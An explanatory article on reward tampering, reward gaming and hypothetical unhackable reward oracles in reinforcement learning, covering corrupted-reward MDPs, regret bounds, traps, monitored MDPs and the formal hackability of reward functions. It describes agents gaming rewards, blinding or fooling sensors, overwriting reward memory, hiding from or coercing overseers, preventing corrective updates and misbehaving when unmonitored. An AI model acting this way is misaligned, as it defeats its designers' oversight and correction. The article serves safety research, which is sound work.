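# Reward tampering and unhackable reward oracles in reinforcement learning

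## What is an unhackable reward oracle?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. The agent gets no other statement of its task, so its designers depend on the reward being right and on the agent being unable to interfere with the machinery that produces it. Reward tampering occurs when the agent inappropriately influences that machinery.

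An unhackable reward oracle is a hypothetical reward source that always gives the scores its designers would want, and whose scores the agent can change only by changing the things the oracle judges. Nobody has built one, and there are arguments that nobody can, at least for tasks in the open world. Temporarily assuming that one exists is still useful, because it separates the problems caused by bad rewards from those that would remain even if the rewards were perfect.

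### Agents, policies and Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $S_t$ and the agent picks an action $A_t$. The world then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which depends on the old state $s$ and the action $a$. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state. What a state includes depends on the task. For a robot vacuum cleaner, it may be the positions of the dirt and the furniture. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that for an agent at large in the world, it may be the state of the whole universe as physics describes it.

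A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for every state, it gives the probability of each action. A standard agent looks for the policy with the highest expected cumulative reward over an episode of $m$ steps,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} R(S_t)\right].$$

Because the agent maximises the sum, a good policy may put up with low rewards now to reach higher ones later.

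The model assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action (the Markov property), that the transition probabilities do not change over time, and that the agent chooses its actions freely. Everitt and colleagues accept these assumptions as roughly true of real agents. They question a further assumption, that the designer can attach rewards to states so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task. A textbook MDP has one reward function, which is correct by stipulation. Describing what goes wrong in practice requires two quantities. The intended reward would correctly score how well the agent is doing the task the designers have in mind, and the observed reward is the number the agent actually receives.

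### Where the number comes from

The reward process is everything that produces the observed reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example, which can illustrate the parts of this process. Suppose a camera photographs the office. A program, the implemented reward function, counts the messes in the picture and converts the count into a reward. It sends the reward to a location in memory, where the learning algorithm reads it. The process also includes the people who wrote the program, or trained it on their judgements of what counts as clean, and who may want to correct it later.

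Any of these parts can fail. The camera shows only some of the office, and a robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes. The program may contain a bad rule. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that clean offices use a lot of bleach and rewards the robot for using it, so the robot pours bleach down the drain. If the program is a learned model, it may give absurdly high scores to some strange inputs. A robot can avoid hearing about new types of mess by hiding whenever the people come by, and an agent whose reward depends on a person has a reason to coerce that person. An agent that gains access to the memory can write any number there.

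*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 proposal for learning reward functions from human feedback, gives a similar list of places where an agent might interfere: the feedback, the observation the reward model uses, the code, and the machine register holding the reward signal.

The bleach rule was wrong before anyone switched the robot on, whereas the memory was correct until the robot overwrote it. To be safe from both problems, a reward source must be guaranteed to be correct from the start and to stay beyond the robot's power to change.

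### Correct and tamper-proof

The phrase "unhackable reward oracle" has no agreed source or definition. The sense that fits the ideal case combines two properties:

- **Correct:** the observed reward always equals the intended reward.
- **Tamper-proof:** the agent can change the oracle's output only by changing the things the oracle judges.

(There is an unrelated technical sense of "unhackable", from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), which describes a relation between two reward functions and is no guarantee about a reward source.)

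The first property has a neat formal version in Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They write $\dot{R}(s)$ for the true reward in state $s$ and $\hat{R}(s)$ for the observed one, and connect them through a corruption function $C_s$:

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big).$$

Correctness means that $C_s$ leaves its input unchanged in every state. Tamper-proofness means that the agent's actions can affect the observed reward only by making the office cleaner.

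A reward source can be secure against tampering and still reward the wrong behavior. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game whose score comes from hitting targets along the course. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, and OpenAI assumed the score would reflect that. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to meet them as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Securing the scoring program would not have helped, because the agent never tampered with it and the fault was in the scoring rule. According to DeepMind (2020), the rewards for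 hitting targets along the way were meant to make the race easier to learn, but they made circling the best policy.

The opposite case is a reward function that is always correct but whose output the agent can overwrite. The rules of a board game determine who has won, so the reward doesn't need to rely on a flawed proxy. But Amodei and colleagues point out that even this score "must be computed somewhere", in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with broad enough powers could tamper with the sensor that counts the points.

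This judge is not correct in every state, because the observed reward departs from the intended one once the agent has overwritten it. A reward that stayed correct in every state, including those after an attack, would leave the agent nothing to gain from tampering. Keeping the two properties separate is still useful in practice, because designers can check the judge's verdicts while it runs as they built it, but a perfect record under those conditions is no evidence about what happens once a more capable agent can tamper with it.

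An unhackable reward oracle may be impossible both to specify and to implement. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), an essay on a researcher's blog, equates writing a reward with no unwanted solutions with building a "utility oracle". It argues that this is impossible in general because assigning the right value to every possible state would take a vast amount of data. Amodei and colleagues argue that no implementation can be perfectly faithful to the abstract goal, because some sequences of actions physically replace the reward function. The data argument is much weaker for board games than for open-ended tasks. The physical argument applies to board games too, but only for agents that can reach the hardware.

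### Gaming, corruption and tampering

Reward hacking is any method of getting high observed reward without doing the intended task. These methods differ in what the agent does to the reward process.

Reward gaming leaves the process alone and exploits a badly specified reward function. The circling boat is the standard example.

Reward-function tampering changes the implemented reward function or the feedback that trains it. In the clearest case, an agent rewrites its own reward program so that it always returns the maximum. Everitt and colleagues also imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself one. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain sequences of moves, so a capable agent could in principle set its own score. An agent can also influence its reward function without tampering,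 since a user may correct the function in response to what the agent does. To distinguish the two, Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper uses the term "intended conditions" for the conditions that the user assumes, perhaps implicitly, will hold and will make the implemented reward function match the intended one, or come to match it. An agent tampers when it influences the function by making those conditions fail.

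Reward-input tampering feeds the reward program false information about the world without changing the program itself. An agent might tape a picture of a clean floor over the camera. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. A robot also changes what its camera shows when it simply turns its head, so Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only when the agent pushes the relation between the world and the input outside the range of variation the designers meant to allow.

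Reward corruption is a broader notion that covers any mismatch between observed and intended reward in some state, whatever its cause. The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues gives the example of a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In the shower state, the corruption function $C_s$ maps every true reward to 1, and the formalism does not distinguish between tampering with the sensor and wandering into a fault. The paper also counts the racing boat and an agent that hijacks its reward channel as cases of reward corruption.

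The 2017 paper on reward corruption covers every cause of a false reward, while the 2021 paper on reward tampering covers only inappropriate influence on the reward process and excludes gaming. However, the 2021 paper also describes input tampering, in which false input leads the reward function to give a false reward, as a special kind of gaming. Using "gaming" only for cases where the reward process is untouched avoids this overlap.

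The distinction between gaming and tampering matters because they need different fixes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* says that a more accurate reward model would in principle fix gaming, whereas tampering may require stronger software and hardware around the model and better protection for the feedback that trains it. Neither fix determines what counts as a loophole, and the same paper warns that designers must distinguish loopholes from welcome surprises such as move 37, an unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo.

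### From rat electrodes to "reward hacking"

The idea of an agent that seeks its reward signal directly is older than research on artificial agents. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner published *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, on rats with electrodes in their brains. In Olds's own account, reprinted in *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), an electrode had missed its target, and the rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received a mild shock. An animal given a lever that delivered the current stimulated its own brain about once every five seconds. After a day without food, a rat in a T-shaped maze with mash at both ends stopped where the current came on and never went on to eat. The first lever-pressing rat did sleep once the experimenter had cut the power, according to Olds, though retellings in the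 AI literature often say that the rats forgot to sleep. The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined the word "wireheading" in a 1969 novella, and AI researchers adopted it for agents that seize control of their own reward. Early theoretical work dealt mostly with that case. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues broadened the subject by treating reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading. They argued that it would also occur in much simpler systems, because of partial views of the world, proxies that fail under optimisation pressure and software bugs. The name "reward tampering" followed in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018).

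Usage has not settled since. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as the kind of reward hacking that interferes with measurement. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists wireheading and reward tampering as separate categories among its six. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the field into flawed reward signals and environments with too few constraints, and concedes that the boundary between the two is fuzzy.

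### Rocks and diamonds

A small example from Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper makes the distinctions concrete. It is a gridworld, a board of square cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The board holds rocks, a diamond and a goal area, and the agent pushes an object by walking into it from the next cell. The task is to bring diamonds, and not rocks, to the goal area. In the plain version the reward at each step is

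$$R_t = \text{diamonds in goal area} - \text{rocks in goal area}.$$

This formula is the intended reward, and the only way to change its value is to move the objects. So the plain version has an unhackable reward oracle within its tiny world.

The next version puts the reward function on the board. Two settings, each either $+1$ or $-1$, fix what a diamond and a rock are worth:

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times \text{diamonds in goal area} + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times \text{rocks in goal area}.$$

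The intended values are $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks, but the settings start out wrong and reward rocks instead of diamonds. Each setting has its own tile, and stepping on the tile flips the setting's sign. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it restores both settings to their intended values. The agent is meant to stay off the setting tiles and not walk around the user. It can therefore tamper without touching a setting, by avoiding the user who would have corrected the settings. A description of the grid alone would not identify any of this as tampering, because the setting tiles are like any others until someone interprets them as a reward function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard MDP alone cannot determine whether an agent has tampered.

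The last version keeps the scoring rule but makes the view unreliable. The agent and its reward function share one camera, which shows only the four cells above and to the right of the agent, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in the same place in the view as the agent moves, until an attempt to add a fifth clears them all. With enough fakes in place, the agent can collect reward by standing next to an empty goal area, but the fakes also obstruct the view it uses to navigate.

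## With a perfect oracle, is what remains ordinary reinforcement learning?

A perfect oracle reduces the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning, and the proof is only a few lines long. But ordinary reinforcement learning is itself hard, and its guarantees depend on conditions that few real tasks meet.

### The reduction

In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues add the corruption function, $\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$, to an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions and with rewards between 0 and 1. This gives two MDPs that differ only in their rewards, which are $\dot{R}$ in the true MDP and $\hat{R}$ in the observed MDP. The designers want the agent to do well in the true MDP, but all its evidence about rewards comes from the observed one.

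Now let an unhackable oracle supply the rewards. Then $C_s(r) = r$ for every state and every reward, so $\hat{R}(s) = \dot{R}(s)$ everywhere. The two MDPs now agree in every component, which makes them the same MDP. Any policy $\pi$ collects the same expected total in both:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{t} \hat{R}(s_k)\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{t} \dot{R}(s_k)\right].$$

The best policy is therefore also the same. Regret is equal in the observed and true MDPs because it is the difference in total intended reward between the best policy that knows the environment and the agent's own behavior. Every guarantee of standard reinforcement learning, including any bound on regret, then also holds in the true MDP.

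If the oracle is wrong in even one reachable state, the two MDPs differ, and an agent that maximises observed reward may seek out that state. The agent must also treat its observed rewards as true, as standard algorithms do. An agent that suspected its rewards were false might discard good evidence, even if its designers knew the oracle was perfect.

### How long learning takes

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) introduced UCRL2, an algorithm with one such guarantee, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. UCRL2 counts how often it has tried each action in each state and what happened next. It then works out which MDPs could plausibly have produced these data, picks the one with the highest achievable average reward, and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. The agent either does well, if the optimism was justified, or gathers data that rules out the optimistic guess. The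 algorithm computes a new policy whenever the count for some state-action pair has doubled.

Jaksch and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 after $t$ steps is at most $34\,D|\mathcal{S}|\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|\,t\log(t/\delta)}$. Everitt and colleagues set $\delta = 1/\sqrt{t}$, which turns the logarithm into $\tfrac{3}{2}\log t$ and gives

$$\text{Regret} \le c \cdot D \cdot |\mathcal{S}| \cdot \sqrt{t\,|\mathcal{A}|\log t}, \qquad c = 34\sqrt{3/2} \approx 41.6.$$

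Here $t$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of states, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions and $\log$ the natural logarithm. $D$ is the diameter of the MDP, which is the average number of steps between the two states that are hardest to travel between, under the best policy for that trip. The bound fails with probability at most $1/\sqrt{t}$. An agent can lose at most 1 per step, so these failures add at most $\sqrt{t}$ to the expected regret.

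The bound grows more slowly than $t$, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. It may shrink very slowly. Take a tiny problem with $D = 10$, $|\mathcal{S}| = 20$ and $|\mathcal{A}| = 4$:

| Steps | Bound on total regret | Bound on average regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| $10^9$ | $2.4 \times 10^9$ | 2.4 |
| $10^{10}$ | $8.0 \times 10^9$ | 0.80 |
| $10^{11}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.27 |
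| $10^{12}$ | $8.8 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.09 |

Average regret can never exceed 1, so the theorem's bound is uninformative at a billion steps and only becomes informative at about 6.3 billion. Even with twenty states and a perfect oracle, an agent acting a thousand times a second would need nearly 32 years to reach the last row of the table.

These are worst-case guarantees, and UCRL2 may learn much faster in an easier environment. Later algorithms also have better guarantees. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) presents UCRL-V, whose regret grows like $\sqrt{D|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|t}$ up to logarithmic factors. This is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{D|\mathcal{S}|}$, or about 14 in the example, ignoring constants. The worst-case rate can't be improved much further. Jaksch and colleagues showed that for any algorithm, some MDP forces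 an expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{D|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|t}$, although their theorem requires at least ten actions and so doesn't cover the tiny example. This regret comes from not knowing the environment, and better rewards cannot remove it.

### What the guarantee assumes

UCRL2 keeps a separate count for every state-action pair, so the sets of states and actions must be finite and, in practice, small. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels. If each picture is a state, the bound is useless over any time span that matters. Practical systems replace the table of counts with a neural network that generalises between similar states, but the UCRL2 theorem doesn't cover these systems.

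The agent must also be able to tell which state it is in. Suppose the office-cleaning robot's camera covers half the room, but the oracle scores the whole room. The robot may then get a high reward after one picture and a low reward after an identical one, because the second time there is a mess behind it. Both rewards are correct, but the robot treats both situations as the same state and learns an average reward that fits neither.

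The environment also has to stay the same, though this condition can be relaxed slightly. If the MDP changes $\ell - 1$ times, Jaksch and colleagues show that restarting UCRL2 on a schedule keeps the regret to the order of $\ell^{1/3}t^{2/3}$, which is worse than $\sqrt{t}$ but still grows more slowly than $t$.

Finite diameter is the condition that matters most for safety. It means the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. Everitt and colleagues adopt it for theoretical convenience, along with the assumption that an agent can stay in any state, and concede that the two together typically don't hold outside toy problems.

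### Traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a two-state example of an irreversible mistake. The agent starts in state $s_1$ and earns 1 per step for as long as it takes action $a$. If it ever takes action $b$, it moves to $s_2$ and earns 0 forever, whatever it does. A second environment is identical except that $a$ and $b$ have swapped roles. If the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, either first action loses all future reward in one of the two. Choosing by coin toss loses half the available reward, on average, in both. Every algorithm has regret that grows in proportion to time in at least one of them.

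Every reward in this example is true, but the agent learns what $b$ does only by taking it, when it is too late to use the information. Asking the oracle about $s_2$ beforehand wouldn't help, since the answer would be 0, which doesn't show which action leads there or whether there is a way back. The plain version of the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, where the rewards are also perfect, has traps of this kind. The agent can only push, so a diamond pushed into a corner outside the goal area stays there for the rest of the episode.

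According to Kosoy, theorists usually avoid the problem of traps either by assuming there are none or by dividing time into episodes and measuring regret so that a disaster in one episode doesn't count against the next. Algorithms with good guarantees on this episodic regret, over sufficiently general classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter because they keep trying things out. This is harmless in a video game that restarts but unacceptable for a spacecraft or in surgery, unless a simulator is good enough to stand in for the real thing.

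An infinite diameter does less harm when it only means that some states are out of reach, but it still makes learning harder. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes a family of environments with a parameter $\varepsilon$. For any $\varepsilon$ above zero, the diameter is $1/\varepsilon$ and the best policy averages a reward of 1 per step. At exactly zero, the diameter is infinite and the best possible average is ½. A learner with no prior knowledge has trouble telling a very small $\varepsilon$ from zero, and the paper proves that no efficient learner can achieve logarithmic regret in the infinite case.

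Kosoy's own approach to traps is to give the agent an advisor. On each round the agent either acts for itself or delegates, in which case the advisor chooses the action and the agent watches. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state it has at least a small probability of taking an action that is best in the long run.

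The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. At regular intervals, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in that state. If so, the action must be safe, because sane advisors take only safe actions, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. It drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen too low.

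In the two-state example, this takes one delegation. The advisor would take only $a$ under one hypothesis and only $b$ under the other, so neither action passes the check. The agent delegates, sees the advisor take $a$, rules out the second hypothesis and takes $a$ from then on.

Kosoy proves bounds on regret and on the number of delegations in terms of $\alpha = 1 - \gamma$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The agent looks ahead roughly $1/\alpha$ steps. The bounds are of order $\alpha^{-3/4}$ for regret and $\alpha^{-1/4}$ for delegations. With a horizon of 100 million steps, they are about a million and about a hundred respectively, before constants that grow roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2. The agent can also perform much better than its advisor. If no action is dangerous, an advisor that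 acts at random counts as sane, and an agent that always delegated would learn nothing from it.

The theorem covers only finite sets of states, actions and hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses has to be right. All the hypotheses share the same reward function, so the agent is uncertain about the environment and the advisor but not about what is good. Kosoy therefore already assumes something like a perfect oracle, and the agent still needs the advisor's help. The requirements for the advisor are also strict, since a human expert who occasionally makes a fatal mistake does not qualify.

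### Paying to see the reward

The reduction also assumed that the agent observes a reward at every step. That may be too expensive if the oracle is a panel of experts or a medical test. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study an agent that chooses when to observe its reward. It aims to maximise the sum of all its rewards, observed or not, minus a penalty $c$ for each observation.

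The analysis starts with bandits, problems with a single state and several actions, or "arms". Over $n$ rounds, the worst-case regret of an ordinary bandit grows like $n^{1/2}$. When the agent must pay to see rewards, it grows like $n^{2/3}$, so over a million rounds the scale goes from 1,000 to 10,000. A rough calculation shows why. Telling apart two arms whose average rewards differ by $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ observations. In an ordinary bandit, each trial of the worse arm loses only $\Delta$, so telling them apart loses about $1/\Delta$ in total. In the paid version, each observation costs $c$ however similar the arms are, so the total is about $c/\Delta^2$. The agent can instead guess, which may lose $\Delta n$. The worst case is the gap at which guessing and telling the arms apart lose the same amount, which is $\Delta \approx n^{-1/2}$ in the ordinary bandit and $\Delta \approx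 n^{-1/3}$ in the paid one.

In a bandit problem, the best plan is to observe rewards for a while and then stop for good. An agent that skips an observation knows no more in the next round and has less time left to use what it might learn, so if observing wasn't worthwhile before, it isn't now. Deciding when to stop is difficult. One more observation rarely changes which arm seems best, so an agent that considers only the value of the next observation will usually stop too soon.

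When there are many states, an agent can observe fewer rewards by choosing which ones to learn. Every game of chess begins from the same position, for example, so learning that position's reward can't help with any decision. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a corridor that forks at the far end, where only the rewards of the two final states are worth observing. Methods that estimated the value of learning each reward separately did better there than methods that observed every state equally often, but they did worse in a plain chain of states. The experiments were small, and Krueger and colleagues caution against treating them as a rigorous evaluation. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) describe the opposite case, where the fork comes early and the agent should observe every reward beyond it because they all affect which branch is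 better.

### Rewards the agent cannot always see

Sometimes the agent can't see the reward, whatever it does. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, imagine a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. If it spills water while the owner is out, it gets no feedback, but the spill is just as bad. Their model adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the reward. The agent's actions can affect the monitor, but the monitor doesn't affect the reward itself. At each step the agent sees either a number or a blank, written $\bot$. It aims to maximise the rewards it would have seen had the monitor always been on, plus any rewards or penalties for using the monitor. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the blanks never occur.

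How the designers treat a blank is therefore critical. If they replace it with a zero, the robot can escape the penalty for a spill by spilling where no sensor reaches, or by breaking the sensor. The zero is a false reward, so the designers have corrupted the reward in a system whose judge was perfect. Parisi and colleagues say that the robot should not conclude that damaging sensors is a good way to avoid negative feedback, or that it can do anything it likes when nobody is watching.

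A well-designed agent may still leave the monitor off. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a button turns monitoring on but incurs a penalty. Once the agent knows where the reward is, the best policy is to walk there without pressing the button, even though the agent won't observe the reward it collects.

Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, assume a truthful monitor, which is a perfect oracle that sometimes hides the reward. The agent can in principle learn the best policy if it can see every reward under some circumstances, but nothing can guarantee this if even one reward always stays hidden, perhaps because the human supervisor never works evenings. In their example, one door leads to a snake, another to gold bars, and a third to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent can never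 see what is behind the third door, so it cannot learn from experience which of the two is there.

Kazemipour and colleagues therefore aim for the policy that is best if every permanently hidden reward takes its lowest possible value. The agent takes the gold, even when the treasure was there. This policy is hard to learn reliably. With the usual optimism about unfamiliar actions, the agent would keep choosing the third door forever, because its uncertainty about that door never shrinks. If it were pessimistic from the start, it would tend not to pursue rewards that it could observe with effort. Their algorithm switches between seeking out rewards it has not yet observed and assuming the worst about those it has never managed to observe. They prove a limit on how much experience the algorithm needs, the first such result for monitored MDPs, and it outperformed an earlier algorithm in about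 four dozen test problems.

These methods use tables of states. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) uses function approximation instead, so an agent can extend what it learned in monitored states to unmonitored ones. This is more practical, but the agent relies on a guess about the reward the oracle would have given.

### A perfect signal that trains an imperfect model

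The same reliance on guesses arises whenever a perfect signal takes too long to obtain during training. If a group of experts needs several days to work out the true score for each outcome, an agent that needs millions of rewards can't wait for them. The usual remedy is to collect true scores for a sample of outcomes, train a reward model on them to predict the score of any outcome, and train the agent on those predictions. Even though every score in the sample is correct, the model can be badly wrong about outcomes unlike any in the sample, and the agent is now maximising the model's output.

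Reward hacking then returns, even though the oracle is still perfect, because the model is now the implemented reward function and a capable agent will search for whatever scores highest under it. Similarly, when researchers adjust an image to maximise a classifier's score for "dog", the result usually doesn't look like a dog, because some strange images score higher than any photograph. If the highest-scoring states of the world are strange in the same way, most of them are probably bad for people.

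Continually updating the reward model works for agents that discover exploits by trying them, because the experts can score each outcome and correct the model. But an agent that plans can use its own model of the world to find an exploit before anyone has seen an example, and if carrying out the plan does permanent harm, the correction comes too late. Such an agent might also foresee that an update would lower its score and prevent the update, which would be reward-function tampering even though the oracle is flawless.

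How serious this is depends on how well reward models generalise. Better models might be accurate enough that the outcomes they score highest are also good ones, if not quite the best. Designers can also penalise outcomes that differ too much from those in the training sample, but this gives the agent a reason to keep the world from changing, even for the better. They can keep the agent's behavior close to that of a trusted earlier system, which limits both how far it can exploit the model and how much it can improve. Or they can drop the reward model and train the agent only on the true scores they can obtain, which leaves no flawed model to exploit but gives the agent far fewer rewards to learn from.

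## If the reward can be trusted, what is left of the problem of specifying the goal?

The answer depends on what the designers can trust about the reward. If they know only that it is tamper-proof, they must still write a reward function, and the agent will receive it as written, including any mistakes, as happened with the racing boat. If they have an unhackable oracle, which is also correct, they don't have to write anything, but the oracle must already contain a complete account of what they want, down to small details. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) repeats an earlier complaint that it is hard to decide how much to penalize a robot for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Whoever builds the oracle must set these penalties in the designers' place.

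### How exact must a written reward be?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives a strict test of whether one reward function can safely stand in for another. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

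Let $R_1$ be the intended reward and $R_2$ the one the designers wrote. The pair is unhackable if no change of policy that raises the written reward lowers the intended one. This definition covers all pairs of policies, not just the best ones, because training often stops short of the best policy and can jump suddenly to a very different one. A written reward may still meet the definition if it gives equal value to some policies that the intended reward ranks differently, so some simplified rewards may be unhackable.

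The paper's example is a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but the designers write $[1, 1, 1]$, so the robot counts clean rooms. This is safe because cleaning more rooms is always better. The best single room is worth 2 and the worst pair 2.5, while the best pair is worth 3.5 and all three rooms 4.5. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, it is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, but a robot choosing between those two rooms and the kitchen alone will leave the kitchen dirty. The same written reward stops being safe once the kitchen is worth more than 2.5, so a designer who doesn't know the kitchen's value can't tell whether the reward is safe.

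Leaving rooms out of the reward is also safe only in some cases. If all three rooms are worth 1 each, the designers can safely omit the kitchen and write $[1, 1, 0]$. If they omit the bedroom too, the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it. If it can choose at random, the earlier example with room values of 1, 1.5 and 2 becomes hackable. A policy of cleaning only the kitchen earns a written reward of 1 and an intended reward of 2. A policy of always cleaning the attic, and cleaning the bedroom one day in five, earns a written reward of 1.2 and an intended reward of 1.3. The written reward is therefore higher for the second policy, even though the first is better by the intended reward.

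The same thing happens in every environment, because total reward is linear in visit counts. The visit count $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. A policy's total reward is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

Each reward function therefore has a direction in the space of visit counts, and a policy earns more total reward the further it lies in that direction. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in visit counts raises the total reward under one and lowers it under the other, and stochastic policies make such a change possible. Over all stochastic policies, then, a pair of reward functions can be unhackable only if the two are equivalent (they rank all policies in the same order) or one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same total).

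If an agent may also toss a coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow, a short proof shows that two nontrivial rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies alike. When the pair is unhackable, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. By mixing these two policies, the agent can reach any point on the scale from worst to best, and each mixture sits at the same point under both rewards. Suppose another policy lies 40 percent of the way up the scale under $R_1$ but 60 percent under $R_2$. The half-and-half mixture scores higher than that policy under $R_1$ and lower under $R_2$, which is a hack. The same argument applies to any gap between the two positions, so every policy must lie equally far up both scales, and the two rewards therefore rank all policies alike.

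The theorem still holds if we consider only good policies, meaning all those that score within some small distance of the best. It also holds for policies that are almost but not quite deterministic.

### How much does a small error matter?

The theorem sets a very high standard for a guarantee but gives little idea of how much harm an imperfect reward will do. It counts any reversal, including slight ones and ones that training is unlikely to reach. The paper acknowledges that a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change instead of washing dishes and score badly for it, but nobody expects it to learn this by accident. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard too restrictive. It argues that a useful definition of reward hacking should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the task, and should specify how low the true reward must fall before the behavior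 counts as hacking.

An example in *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, shows how much the harm from optimizing a faulty reward can vary. Suppose people value happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ equally, so the intended reward is $x + y$. Limited resources require that $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and neither quantity can fall below zero. The best achievable total is about 6.64, with equal amounts of each. Optimizing a reward that measures only happiness raises $x$ to about 4.25 and lowers $y$ to zero, for a total of about 4.25. This leaves people worse off if the world started at $(3, 3)$, where the total was 6, but slightly better off if it started at $(2, 2)$, where the total was 4.

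In these models, where every feature uses up resources, full optimisation drives everything the reward omits to its lowest possible level, so the damage depends on how low that level is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who introduced the model in 2020, give a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large if some omitted feature can fall far enough. Neth replies that the feature may not be able to fall that far, and that their condition rules out any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get. Both points seem right to me and limit where the theorem applies, but neither makes it safe to omit features from the reward.

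In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can usually fix the objective afterwards. But they argue that once an agent is capable enough, pursuing a fixed consequentialist objective tends to end in catastrophe.

### Fewer policies and imperfect plans

Designers can also limit what the agent can do. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* claimed that for any finite set of policies, at least two of which have different visit counts, every reward function has another non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap in this theorem. With exactly two policies, a non-trivial reward either ranks them as the intended reward does, which makes it equivalent, or reverses their order,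 which makes it hackable. The same holds for any number of policies whose visit counts all lie on one straight line. The corrected theorem excludes this case.

The proof gradually changes the intended reward $R_1$ into its opposite, $-R_1$, which reverses every strict preference between policies. At some point along the way, a strict preference first becomes a tie. No preference has reversed yet, so the reward at that point is still unhackable, but the tie means it is no longer equivalent to $R_1$. If the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line, the path can avoid rewards that rank all policies equally.

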